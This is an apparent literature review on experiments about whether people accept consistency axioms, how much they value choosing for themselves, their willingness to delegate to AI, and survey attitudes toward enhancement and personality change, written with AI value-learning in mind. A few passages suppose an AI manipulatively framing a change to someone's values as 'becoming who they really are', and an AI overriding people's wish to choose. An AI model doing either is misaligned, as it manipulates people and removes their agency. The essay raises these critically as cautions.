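In 468 cases, people's choices conflicted with a rule they had adopted. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of these cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret an original choice that someone later revised to fit a rule as a mistake by that person's own standards, because the person knew more about what the rule implied when revising it. They don't conclude that violations in general are mistakes.

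### Whether people were deferring to the experimenter

People in experiments sometimes do what they think the experimenter wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. The control rules help test for this, because someone who merely wanted to be agreeable, or to avoid the effort of choosing, should have adopted them too. But 64.5% of subjects adopted none of them. Subjects also handled conflicts with the control rules differently from conflicts with the consistency rules, dropping the control rule in 35% of cases and changing their choices to fit it in 20%.

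Even so, 20% is a lot for rules that Nielsen and Rehbeck designed to be unappealing. It suggests that some people will change a choice involving real money just because it conflicts with a rule on the screen. Those who adopted a control rule may have been unusually careless, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also looked at people who had adopted both a rule and its opposite. These people changed their choices in 40% of conflicts with the real rule and 19% of conflicts with the control. So deference to rules in general could explain a good part of the revisions in the laboratory, but not all.

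For independence, it could account for all of them. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran an online experiment on this axiom with 500 people, of whom 75% adopted it and 25% adopted its opposite. When people's choices conflicted with the rule they had adopted, they changed the choices to fit in 31% of cases, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. They clearly found independence more attractive in the abstract, but they were no more willing to change their choices for it than for its opposite.

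The online subjects also took a test of how far people reflect before they respond, made up of questions with a tempting wrong answer. When their choices conflicted with independence, people with below-average scores changed their choices in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. Among people with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. If reflection led people to accept independence, we would expect the opposite pattern. This is only a correlation, and a few puzzles are a crude measure of reflection, but it gives some reason to doubt that a more thoughtful version of a person would accept this axiom.

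The control rules can only detect subjects who would go along with any rule at all. They would miss a subject who guessed which rules economists approve of, adopted those and rejected their opposites. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, also suspect that the absurd rules made the sensible ones look better by comparison.

Some evidence, however, suggests that people are not merely deferring to what they read. Herweg and colleagues review several studies in which people reconsidered their earlier choices without hearing about any rule, and their choices generally moved closer to expected utility. In Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, 53% of those who read the argument for obeying the sure-thing principle followed it, compared with 36% of those who read Allais's argument. If people had merely been deferring, these figures should have been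 similar. Kruse also found in a related experiment that people were equally likely to switch whether they read only the opposing argument or both arguments.

### The replication

Bayle and colleagues first reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data. The original analysis pooled all the conflicts, which gave more weight to people who had broken many rules and to rules that appeared in more questions. Bayle and colleagues corrected for much of this and looked at each rule separately. They confirmed that people preferred every rule to its opposite. But they found that people were more willing to change their choices to follow a rule than to follow its control in only two cases, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

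This doesn't show that people were happy to break the other four rules. For repeat choice, people changed their choices in 79% of conflicts and never dropped the rule. Bayle and colleagues found no significant difference because few people had adopted the opposite rule, leaving only seven conflicts with it. The result for independence is more informative because the much larger online experiment also found no difference.

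In March 2025 they ran a new preregistered online experiment with 451 Americans. It tested only the rule about irrelevant alternatives, for which the original result had looked strong. A typical question added an obviously inferior gamble to a pair to see whether people would change their choice between the original two. In one of Nielsen and Rehbeck's questions, people chose between a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $10, sometimes with a 20% chance of $7 as a third option.

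The main findings held up but were weaker. This time 78% adopted the rule and 51% adopted its opposite, so at least 29% adopted both. People who had adopted the rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't (18% against 19% of the time). On average, those who had adopted and broken the rule changed their choices in 21% of conflicts, compared with 7% for the control. People therefore treated the rule as having some authority of its own, but they left most of the conflicting choices unchanged.

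Half of the participants adopted a rule designed to be unattractive, so the 78% who adopted the sensible one cannot all have done so because they understood it and agreed with it. Some inattention is normal in online experiments, and Nielsen and Rehbeck's online subjects were less careful than their student subjects. But researchers could not detect this by asking people only whether they wanted to be consistent.

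### When there is a reason to break the rule

The experiment by Herweg and colleagues, run at the University of Bonn in 2022, gave people more room to disagree with the rules. It had no control rules, and the instructions called each rule a "choice assistant". At the end, people reviewed together all their choices relating to a rule, including those that already obeyed it. The rules were dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a broader version of repeat choice, which also covers gambles that look different but offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.

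Herweg and colleagues also chose gambles where people might have a reason to break the rules. In one question, the same random number determined the euro prize for both gambles.

| Gamble | 18% of numbers | 20% of numbers | 42% of numbers | 20% of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| L2 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Both gambles offer a 20% chance of 30 euros, but L1 offers a 42% chance of 9 euros and L2 only 38%. L1 therefore dominates L2. But someone who chooses L1 may win nothing and know that L2 would have paid 30 euros. A person who minds that kind of regret could choose L2 without misreading anything.

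People adopted these rules less readily than in Ohio. Of the 237 subjects in the main experiment, 83% adopted dominance, 68% transitivity, 54% repeat choice and 40% branch independence. Herweg and colleagues then examined where each person ended up on each rule, 948 cases in all. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up adopting the rule and obeying it, and as intentional if the person ended up declining the rule and still breaking it.

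In 59% of cases the person never broke the rule, and 16% were unclear. In the remaining 25%, about 70% of violations were intentional and about 30% were mistakes. The exception was dominance, where intentional violations and mistakes were roughly equally common.

Herweg and colleagues report in their abstract that 52% of people reject the normative value of the axioms, but this figure covers only those whose behaviour they could classify. Of all 237 subjects, 55 broke at least one rule intentionally and none by mistake, 26 broke rules only by mistake, and 26 broke none at all. More than half of the subjects fitted none of these patterns.

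"Intentional" is also a strong word for some of these cases. A person who declined a rule at the start, broke it, and then changed nothing counts as having broken it intentionally. They may have rejected the rule, wanted to choose for themselves, or been tired when they reviewed their choices. In about 29% of the intentional cases, the person had changed their mind about the rule, which is better evidence of a considered rejection.

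### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about whom to count. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had adopted a rule and then broken it, which excluded anyone who had rejected the rule from the start. When Herweg and colleagues also excluded such people, the share of clear violations that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule. For dominance it fell from 45% to 13%, and for branch independence from 91% to 63%. People who have adopted a rule are likely to be sympathetic to it, so the Ohio results can't show how most people would resolve a conflict. Including everyone has the opposite drawback, because someone who declines a rule hasn't necessarily rejected it.

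The display of the gambles seems to matter less. Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 people the same gambles in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, which doesn't show what the other gamble would have paid. Nobody broke dominance any more, since the better gamble was easy to spot. But for the other three rules, between 71% and 87% of the clear violations were still intentional. The possibility of regret therefore can't explain most of the difference between Bonn and Ohio. The remaining possible explanations are the missing control rules, the more neutral wording and the joint review of choices, but the experiment changed all three at once.

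It also matters which rule people have broken. Bayle and colleagues point out that dominance, independence and branch independence involve mixtures of gambles, which people find hard to think about. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects also left the most conflicts in place for these rules. People may be unable to see their violation of a complicated rule as a mistake, even when the rule is explained to them. Bayle and colleagues also suggest that people who break independence are rejecting it, which is a different explanation because someone has to understand a rule to reject it.

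Two questions from Nielsen and Rehbeck's appendix help to separate these explanations. In one, gamble A offers a 10% chance of $1.25, a 5% chance of $9 and an 85% chance of $9.75. Gamble B offers a 5% chance of $1.25, a 5% chance of $1.50 and a 90% chance of $9.75. B is just A with some of the prizes raised. Yet 59 people who had adopted the dominance rule chose A, and 27 of them kept both the rule and the choice after being shown the conflict. Keeping both is hard to justify, so confusion or lack of effort is the likelier explanation.

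In the other question, people chose between 10 dollars for certain and an 80% chance of 13.50 dollars, and also between a 25% chance of 10 dollars and a 20% chance of 13.50 dollars. The second choice is the first with both chances of winning cut to a quarter, so independence requires the same answer to both. Of the 37 people who had adopted the rule and broke it here, 21 left the conflict in place, 11 changed their choices and 4 dropped the rule. Unlike the people who chose gamble A, they had an intelligible reason available, the one Allais gave, because only one of the four options is certain, but Nielsen and Rehbeck's data can't show how many had it in mind. Humphrey and Kruse's experiment is better evidence that people can knowingly reject independence, because its participants were given explanations of both the principle and the case against it in terms of choices they had just made.

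People probably also find a rule more attractive when it is stated in the abstract, because they don't think of the cases in which they would regret following it. But a person can sincerely want both a rule and an exception to it, and asking about the abstract rule shows whether people want their choices to obey it generally, which a single pair of gambles cannot show.

### People who keep the conflict

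In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, people left 37% of conflicts in place, keeping both a rule and choices that broke it. In the online experiment on independence, people left 40% in place. These results come closest to the behaviour of someone who prefers to stay inconsistent.

Many of these people may have been tired. They left 31% of conflicts in place the first time they faced one for a given rule and 40% the last time, though this difference could be due to chance. The pattern is much clearer in another version of the experiment, where people had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves instead of adopting a rule. They adopted more rules, so they faced more conflicts, and the share they left in place rose from 33% to 65%. Someone who valued being inconsistent would have no obvious reason to value it more towards the end of the session.

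Nielsen and Rehbeck also asked people whether they would rather have an extra dollar or have their revised choices count for payment. 46% of people preferred the revision for at least one rule. The others may still have cared about being consistent, because a dollar was a high price for a revision. The gambles in a question differed in expected value by just under 1.75 dollars on average, so correcting a choice would often have gained them little.

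Humphrey and Kruse's figures are a better guide to how many people knowingly stay inconsistent. After reading an explanation of how they had broken the sure-thing principle, 28 of their 147 subjects (19%) broke it again with real money at stake. Some of them may not have understood the explanation. Those who agreed with Allais in rejecting the principle wouldn't have regarded themselves as inconsistent.

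Nielsen and Rehbeck cite the decision theorists Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, who argue that a general rule will naturally sometimes conflict with what a person wants in a particular case. The person can reasonably keep both, following the rule on one occasion and their preference on another. Marino similarly proposes that people set priorities among their values case by case.

### From gambles to conflicting wants

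The experiments provide some evidence that hardly anyone is attached to circular preferences. When Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects found that they had broken transitivity, they changed their choices in 66% of cases and dropped the rule in 5%. For most people, circular preferences seem to be incoherent in Worsnip's sense, and an idealised self would probably get rid of them. There is much less reason to expect an idealised self to get rid of preferences that violate independence, since the revisions may reflect only a general tendency to follow rules, and a good argument can lead people away from the axiom as well as towards it.

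None of the experiments tested completeness. People had to choose one gamble or the other in every question and couldn't say that they were unable to compare them. Someone with a gap in their preferences would have had to pick anyway, and might well have picked differently the next time, which would have counted as breaking the repeat-choice rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this rule with gambles that people in an earlier study had found almost equally good, so people had little to lose by making their answers match. Sally would have much more to lose by ranking philosophy against charity, and her willingness to make her choices between gambles consistent would be no evidence of whether she wanted to rank the two.

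The prizes were also all sums of money, so nobody had to weigh one kind of value against another. A person who adopts independence for gambles of up to 30 dollars has a view about how to pursue a single good under uncertainty, but could still want to remain torn between solitude and family life.

Adopting a rule meant giving up a choice, and people are often reluctant to let anyone else choose for them. But the rule only extended choices that participants had already made, and they had examined it before adopting it. They later made any revisions themselves, one conflict at a time, and could leave any conflict as it was.

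When discussing policy, Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that if someone wants their choices to satisfy independence, a policymaker might make that person better off by giving them something they wouldn't have chosen but which fits the axiom. They ask whether an adviser could improve people's retirement savings in the same way. In their own experiment, though, people left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved, and in another 13% they decided to drop the rule. A policymaker who enforced the rule would have overruled them in all of these cases.

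## Experiments on the value of deciding for oneself

A policymaker who enforced the independence axiom on people's savings would be making choices that savers would otherwise make themselves. Someone could object to this without disagreeing with the axiom. Whether people would accept the policy depends on what they think of the axiom and how much they value choosing for its own sake.

### Handing choices to a rule

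In the Bonn experiment, Herweg and colleagues similarly asked whether people who break the axioms would like to delegate their choices to someone who chooses rationally. Subjects could accept a "choice assistant", which would apply a single axiom to a problem they hadn't yet seen.

The 237 subjects in the main experiment accepted the assistant in 61% of cases. The label "assistant" may have affected this rate. Acceptance averaged 64% among the 112 people who saw the plainer display, compared with 85% for the same four axioms in Ohio, where Nielsen and Rehbeck called them "rules".

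Some people withdrew their consent once they saw where the assistant disagreed with them. The 112 people had 95 conflicts between an assistant they had accepted and a choice they had made. They dismissed the assistant in 36% of these conflicts, changed their choices to match the assistant's in 11%, and left 52% as they were. In Ohio, people had dropped the rule in 14% of conflicts over the same axioms and changed their choices in 44%. The difference was largest for transitivity, where nobody in this group changed their choices to comply in any of the 42 conflicts, whereas people in Ohio did so two-thirds of the time. The evidence that people readily give up circular preferences is therefore weaker than the Ohio figures suggest.

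The procedure in Bonn may explain part of the difference, because people had to click through to another screen before they could change anything, which made it easy to leave a conflict alone. But that doesn't explain why those who did change something mostly dismissed the assistant instead of deferring to it. One dismissal could also count towards two conflicts, although Herweg and colleagues found much the same pattern when they counted it towards only one.

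An assistant that applies one known rule is an unusual delegate, and people may decline to use it because they reject the rule or because they want to choose for themselves. To separate these motives, an experiment has to measure how much people value choosing for its own sake.

### The price of keeping control

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, studied the value of deciding for oneself with a two-player game between a principal and an agent. Whoever is in charge of a project picks one of two versions and decides how much effort to put in. Effort uses up points and sets the chance of success, so an effort of 60 gives a 60% chance. The principal starts in charge but can name the minimum effort she would require from the agent to hand over control.

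In one round, success pays the principal 220 points if she picks the version and 190 if the agent picks the one that suits him. Failure pays her 100 either way. If she keeps control and puts in an effort of 60, she has a 60% chance of success and pays 36 points for the effort. She ends up with 184 points or 64, which is 136 on average. If she hands over to an agent who puts in 40, she has a 40% chance of 190 points and otherwise gets 100, which is also 136 on average. A principal who cared only about her average earnings would therefore hand over to any agent willing to put in at least 40. If she instead insists on at least 60, which would bring her 154 points on average, she turns down offers worth up to 18 points more than she can earn by keeping control.

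A principal might be this demanding for other reasons, such as disliking risk or caring what the agent earns. To account for these, Bartling and colleagues later showed each principal the same two gambles, with both players' payoffs but no mention of the game, and asked what guaranteed sum she would accept in place of each. If she valued the gamble from handing over control more than the gamble from keeping it, though she had treated them as equally good in the game, the difference was how much she valued being in charge. They found that people value decision rights beyond what they earn from them. But the method relies on principals finding their exact threshold in a complicated game, and a principal who mistakenly sets it too high will seem to value control. The right to decide also gave principals power over another person's earnings, which someone could value without caring about running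 their own affairs.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), in *The Control Premium*, used a simpler task that removed this power. Students at the University of Delaware previewed questions from their own quiz and from a partner's, and estimated the chance that each of them would answer correctly. They then chose between pairs of bets, where one bet paid 20 dollars if they answered a certain question correctly and the other paid the same if their partner correctly answered a different one. A student who gives herself a 50% chance and her partner 58%, but still bets on herself, gives up 1.60 dollars in expected winnings by her own estimate.

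If the students had held accurate beliefs and cared only about money, they would have bet on themselves half the time. They did so in 59.9% of 813 choices. If they had cared only about money but relied on their own estimates, the figure would have been 56.3%, so overconfidence explains about two-thirds of the excess and a preference for control explains the rest. The average student was willing to give up at most $0.62 to $1.19 of expected winnings to keep control, or 8% to 15% of what a bet was worth. The range reflects two ways of treating students who never faced a choice that showed how much they would give up.

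The published version, *The Control Premium* by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), reports a wider gap. People bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, while their beliefs justified doing so only 56.4% of the time. The 64.9% figure matches a condition in the working paper in which students saw the two questions but made no estimates. Owens and colleagues suspected that people are embarrassed to pay for control when they can see from the numbers that it is a bad deal.

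The students differed in how much they valued control. Of the 84 whose choices could be analysed individually, 45 always took the bet they thought more likely to pay. Of the other 39, 24 behaved as if they had a fixed price for control, betting on themselves when it cost less than that price and on their partner when it cost more. A few of these 24 had a negative price, meaning they would give up money to depend on their partner. For at least these 24, the taste for or against control looks like an ordinary preference that they trade off consistently against money.

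### Choosing between equally good options

In the quiz, people controlled their payoff by earning it. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) isolated the act of choosing by first finding two gambles that a person liked equally, so it made no difference to the person's prospects who picked between them.

In the online experiment, gamble A always offered a 75% chance of 1,600 points and a 25% chance of 600. Gamble B offered an even chance of 600 points or a larger prize, which varied over ten rounds. *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy* by Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), an earlier version of the study, describes one person who took B whenever the prize was at least 2,200 points and A whenever it was 2,180 or less. This person therefore found the two gambles about equally good at a prize of 2,190. The experimenters then offered the gambles at that prize and asked,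 at a series of prices, whether the person wanted to pick one or let an anonymous stranger do it. The stranger received a fixed fee and had nothing to gain from either gamble.

The 1,422 participants would pay 67 points on average to choose for themselves, about 5% of Gamble A's average value of 1,350 points. The median was 12 points, or less than 1%. A majority of 53.8% would pay something to choose, giving up 14% of the gamble's value on average. Another 19.1% would pay nothing either way, and the remaining 27.1% would give up 9% of the value on average to have the stranger choose.

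This last group matters for any claim about what people in general would want after reflection. Some of its members may have answered carelessly, since the group's share falls to 21.8% among people whose earlier choices between gambles were highly consistent. But an extrapolation that gave everybody a wish to make their own choices would still be wrong about the rest.

Freundt and colleagues also ran a version in which a coin toss replaced the stranger. The average amount people would pay to choose for themselves fell by half, though 46.7% would still pay something. They cite a 2017 experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which 29% of people paid to let a coin decide between two gambles.

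These preferences conflict with the consistency axioms if only the money counts. The independence axiom implies that someone who is indifferent between gambles A and B should also be indifferent between either gamble and a coin toss that decides which one they get. Anyone who pays to avoid the toss, or to have it, violates the axiom. An AI that made people's choices consistent while counting only money would treat their wish to choose as an error and remove it. It could preserve both the wish and the axiom by counting who made the choice as part of the outcome. Similarly, a consistent ranking can place being conflicted above being consistent. By settling what counts as part of the outcome, the designer decides whether a preference about agency is a value or a mistake before the system corrects anyone.

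### When the delegate is an AI

The coin result suggests that people mind losing a choice less when no other person takes it over. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, found something similar with AI. In two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, they measured how willing the same people were to hand decisions to an AI and to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the delegates performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. If their reluctance came mainly from distrust of machines, we would expect them to prefer the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that what looks like an aversion to algorithms may be largely a general preference for making one's own decisions.

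This assumes that people fully believed what they had learned about the delegates. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. Its participants revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence warranted. Someone who first thinks an AI is right 60% of the time, then sees evidence that supports 80%, would end up at about 70%. If they think they are right 75% of the time themselves, they will keep the decision even if they place no value on control. Beliefs about accuracy strongly predicted delegation, as did general trust in automation, while knowledge of AI made no reliable difference. People also delegated travel planning and questions about images more than grammar tasks.

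People are most willing to give up control when they trust the delegate and don't care much about doing the task themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 American adults, found that expecting to save money made people keener on automation, while fear of losing personal fulfilment made them less keen. Many would let an AI do much of a task if they kept the final say.

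### Whether better information would remove the preference

Idealised preferences usually assume better information, so they would not include a wish for control that rests on false beliefs. Overconfidence is the clearest example of such a belief. Two-thirds of the excess self-reliance in the quiz experiment would disappear if people estimated their chances correctly. The remaining third is harder to explain as a mistake, because Owens and colleagues measured each person's willingness to pay for control against that person's own estimates.

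People also usually know less about a partner than about themselves, and may bet on themselves because they dislike vague odds. Owens and colleagues tested this by also telling some students the partner's score on an earlier quiz, the partner's own estimate, and how often previous participants had answered the question correctly. With this information, the excess of bets on themselves that beliefs could not explain fell from 4.4 percentage points to 0.4 across all choices, but the average price that individual students put on control rose from about $0.80 to about $1.50. Owens and colleagues attribute the fall to a few students who repeatedly bet on their partner against their own estimates. They conclude that the premium doesn't depend on vague odds, but the best-informed group had only 26 students, which is too few to settle the question.

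Freundt and colleagues' design leaves participants with fewer false beliefs that information could correct. They know both gambles and like them equally, so the delegate's skill is irrelevant. For the most consistent participants, any remaining advantage from choosing was worth less than 1% of the gambles' value. People could still be paying to choose because they falsely feel that a gamble is luckier when they pick it themselves. A well-informed person would lose that feeling and might stop paying.

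Dislike of blame is a poor explanation for wanting control, since it should make people want to delegate. Owens and colleagues cite experiments in which people use an intermediary to shift responsibility for a harmful decision. Dislike of blame could help explain the minority who pay a stranger to choose for them, although nobody else could blame them for a bad result.

Distrust of the delegate's competence can't explain why people pay to choose between equally good gambles, but the delegate's identity does matter, since the price halved when the delegate was a coin. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, tried to separate the motives in France and Japan. They compared desires for independence from others, power and self-reliance, and found that only self-reliance had a significant effect in either country. This doesn't fit easily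 with the coin result, which suggests that people do care about keeping another person out of their decisions. The tasks were different, and the value of control may have different sources in each. If self-reliance is the main source, the desire for control resembles the wish to be responsible for one's own changes, which a person could keep even after learning everything about the delegate.

### Control over one's own values

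The sums in these experiments were tiny. Bonuses in the first wave of Freundt and colleagues' study averaged 2.09 pounds for two gambles, so the average participant would have paid about five pence to choose. We can't scale this up to estimate what somebody would pay to keep control of their own values. At higher stakes, the percentage people would pay might rise because they care more about the decision, or fall because five pence is little enough to spend on a whim. Freundt and colleagues warn that the preference may depend heavily on context.

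Delegating a gamble also leaves a person's preferences unchanged, so they can still disagree with the choice, regret having delegated and choose for themselves next time. Someone who lets an AI settle whether philosophy matters more to them than charity may not want to reverse the decision afterwards, because it has changed what they value. People who happily delegate a gamble might refuse to delegate this kind of decision, and people who pay to pick their own gamble might welcome help with a conflict that has troubled them for years.

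Freundt and colleagues' method could not easily measure the value of choice for someone torn in this way. It adjusts a prize until the person switches, which shows where the two options are equally good for them. A small raise won't make someone switch between two careers they can't compare, so there is no such point to find. Choosing may matter more to such a person than to someone who is indifferent, if the choice helps to determine who they become.

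It is also unclear how well any one of these measures captures a person's general attitude to control. Freundt and colleagues found no relationship between people's willingness to pay and their answers to several psychological questionnaires, including one about how much people like to make their own decisions and stay in charge. They think the questionnaires measure something different, mainly how free and in control people feel. But a system that learned agency preferences from questionnaires would reach different conclusions about individuals from one that learned them from paid choices. Average willingness to pay was similar in separate online and laboratory samples, but this does not show that the same person would name the same price a year later.

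An experiment closer to the question would offer people an agent that had learned their preferences and chose more consistently than they did, then ask what they would pay to keep choosing for themselves. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) already includes much of this design. Its 296 subjects chose between pairs of gambles. Two AI agents then predicted what each subject would choose in 13 similar pairs, one using the subject's past choices and the other using instructions the subject had written. But the subjects decided only which agent should act for them, not whether to have one.

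## Surveys and field data on changing oneself and giving up control

Laboratory measures of control involve decisions that don't change the person making them. Surveys can cover changes to the person, such as taking a drug to become kinder, and records of real behaviour can show people giving up control of decisions that matter to them. Most of the surveys cover single traits rather than conflicts between wants, so they provide only indirect evidence about people's views on becoming a consistent agent.

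### Altering oneself with a drug or a device

*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to enhance their own social, emotional and cognitive traits. People were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they are. For example, they were more willing to take a drug for concentration than for social comfort. In one study, according to the review *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, 357 people rated their willingness to enhance each of 19 traits.

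Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists traits by how fundamental people judged them to be, from reflexes and rote memory at the bottom to empathy and kindness at the top. Consistency is not on the list. The closest item is self-control, which came exactly in the middle, just above absent-mindedness. More self-control would help someone carry out a decision, but they could still have conflicting wants, such as solitude and family life. A treatment that removed one of those wants would change what the person cares about, which seems closer to changing their kindness than their concentration. If so, people would probably be reluctant to take it, but the study's participants did not rate such a treatment.

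People mentioned authenticity more often than any other concern. Riis and colleagues also found that moral approval of an enhancement strongly predicted whether people wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it. Someone can therefore think a change is permissible and still not want it for themselves. An AI system that learned only what people consider acceptable would not learn which changes they want for themselves.

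An advertising slogan was enough to remove this reluctance. When the slogan presented a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it, people became more interested in the drug and no longer preferred to enhance less fundamental traits. Perhaps the slogan eased a real worry by suggesting that the drug would release something already there. But an AI seeking permission to make someone consistent could also describe the change as helping them become who they really are, whether or not this was true. A preference that depends so much on how the change is described is not very stable under influence.

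*Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair* (Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues, 2018) asked 894 American participants about an imaginary brain-stimulation device with no side effects. On a scale from 1 to 5, 449 of them rated how likely they would be to use it on themselves, and the other 445 rated how likely they would be to use it on other people. They gave ratings for enhancing each of 16 functions in healthy people and for repairing it after a brain injury. The 16 functions were the eight most and eight least fundamental traits from the earlier drug study, so this study omitted the middle three, including self-control.

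People deciding for others were much more willing to alter fundamental functions than people deciding for themselves. Averaged across both groups, people were as willing to alter fundamental functions as other ones, which seems to contradict Riis and colleagues. But Riis and colleagues asked only about people's own traits, so their results are better compared with those of the group deciding for themselves. On that comparison, the two studies disagree less than their main results suggest.

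The participants nevertheless judged it slightly more morally acceptable to alter themselves than to alter others. The device was in short supply, so some participants may simply have been generous. Even so, if an AI asked people how to improve their neighbours, they might approve changes that the neighbours would decline.

### Refusing at any price

In a much larger survey in October 2025, Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026, *Human Enhancement Technologies*) asked 5,556 American adults whether any benefit would be enough. The sample roughly matched the population in age, education and other characteristics. Each person read about one technology, such as an implant that improves memory and concentration. The descriptions varied at random in whether they presented the technology as restoring a normal ability or raising it above normal, and in whether the 1% risk was of mild or severe side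 effects.

About 53% of people said they would adopt the technology they read about. The share was about five percentage points lower when the technology went beyond restoring a normal ability. Possible severe side effects, such as neurological damage, lowered it by about the same amount.

People who declined a health or productivity technology could then name the benefit that would change their minds, or tick a box to say they would refuse regardless of the benefit. They could name up to ten extra years of healthy life for a health technology, or a pay rise of up to 100% for a productivity technology. About 28% of everyone who read about these technologies said they would refuse regardless. Describing the technology as enhancing rather than restorative raised this share by about nine percentage points, while severe side effects raised it by only about 3.5. In their explanations, people who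 would refuse regardless mentioned moral boundaries, human nature and dependence on technology far more often than those who would adopt the technology.

Making an ordinary person a fully consistent agent would also take them well beyond what is normal. If people reacted to this change as they did to these technologies, a substantial minority would refuse it no matter how much money it saved them.

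The survey may overstate how many people would refuse absolutely. Respondents gave up nothing by ticking a box, and about 71% had never heard of such technologies or knew little about them. Some may have ticked it just to say no firmly. Immordino and colleagues did not ask about changes to a person's values, and a memory implant could leave all of someone's conflicting wants intact.

Most people who would never adopt the technology did not want to ban it for others. Only about 6% of all respondents favoured a ban, while 44% wanted it to be legal but tightly controlled. So for many people, refusing seems to be a decision about their own lives. A preference against being made consistent would also be about one's own life. An AI that respected such refusals could still offer the change to people who wanted it.

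### Changing by one's own efforts

According to Hudson and colleagues (2018), about 85–95% of people in questionnaire studies want to increase each of the "big five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. These wishes are slightly more common among young people.

People may also find it easier to express a wish to change on a questionnaire, such as wanting to be a little more organised, than to act on it. But some evidence suggests that these answers reflect more than polite approval of good qualities. Hudson and Roberts (2014), in *Goals to change personality traits*, ran three studies in which people kept daily diaries. People's goals to change their traits were distinct from their more general motives and negatively correlated with their daily behaviour. For example, people who behaved in a less outgoing way tended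 to have a stronger wish to become more extraverted.

These findings are compatible with the reluctance to take drugs, because people can want to become more sociable without accepting every method of getting there. A person might happily join a choir to overcome shyness but refuse a pill that would work overnight. They would object to the process of change, not to the resulting self, and they might also be glad to become more consistent by their own efforts.

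Conscientiousness is the closest of the five traits to consistency, since conscientious people tend to do what they planned. Emotional stability may also make someone's behaviour steadier. But neither trait requires a person to rank everything they care about. Sally, who is torn between philosophy and charity, could work diligently and calmly as a philosopher and still be just as torn. The large majority who want to become more conscientious may therefore have no wish to become consistent agents.

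Sun and Goodwin (2020), in *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, asked 800 people to rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. Another 958 people who knew them well rated the same traits and said how much they wanted the person to change each one. Both groups wanted less change in moral traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, than in anxiety, sociability or productiveness, even after accounting for how much of each trait people already had.

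The answers from friends and relatives make it less likely that people were merely flattering themselves, because vanity doesn't explain as well why someone's friends would also see no need for them to become more honest. The result also fits the drug studies, in which people ranked kindness and empathy as the most fundamental traits. People may be especially unwilling to have one of their conflicting commitments removed if they see those commitments as part of their moral character, but keen to get rid of the conflict if they see it as a source of anxiety or a drain on their productivity. Sally could easily see her own conflict in both ways.

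Psychologists have proposed that people resist moral improvement partly because they want to stay the same. Leach and Iyer, citing the work on moral traits, write that the desire for self-consistency and the desire to think well of oneself can outweigh the desire for self-improvement. Self-consistency here means continuing to fit one's existing picture of oneself. Wanting it could make someone refuse to become a consistent agent, because they would no longer recognise themselves.

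### Other meanings of consistency

Robert Cialdini, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom published the Preference for Consistency scale, a questionnaire, in 1995. *A validation study of the preference for consistency scale* (Nail et al., 2001) describes it as concerned with how much people value characteristics such as stability, predictability and reliability, which is not what its name might suggest to a designer of value-learning systems. In that study, high and low scorers responded to a story in which a friend failed to turn up for a meeting. This is a sensible test of how people feel about unreliability, but it has little to do with the consistency axioms.

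Someone can be perfectly predictable and still violate those axioms. The dealer can easily exploit Francene because her circular preferences are so predictable. A person who spends every January wondering whether to move back to their home town, and never decides, is both stable and torn. A high scorer might want to remove such conflicts to become more reliable, or might refuse any treatment that did this because it would make them a different person from the one their friends know, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

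The scale is more useful as evidence that people differ. Psychologists can sort people into high and low scorers, so people probably don't all have the same attitude to changes in their own consistency. An AI would have to find out what each person wanted, and would need a different questionnaire to do so.

Culture probably accounts for some of these differences. *Culture, Identity Consistency, and Subjective Well-Being* (Suh, 1999) compared how similarly 123 Korean and 84 American university students saw themselves in different social roles. A student might, for instance, see themselves as talkative with friends but quiet with their parents. Suh also collected reports from one friend and one family member of each student.

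The Koreans saw themselves less consistently across roles than the Americans did. Their well-being depended less on consistency, and they were less likely to get positive feedback from others for it. Suh found a similar but weaker pattern when comparing men and women in the United States. According to Suh, North American cultures traditionally emphasise consistency, while East Asian cultures more often regard the different sides of a person as coexisting realities rather than contradictions.

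So if Americans want to be consistent, part of the reason may be that other people reward it. A person who thought carefully about this might decide that they had really wanted approval, and then care less about consistency. But the same reasoning applies to someone who is comfortable with contradictions because the people around them are. Extrapolation cannot just remove whatever culture has contributed, because that might leave very little of either person.

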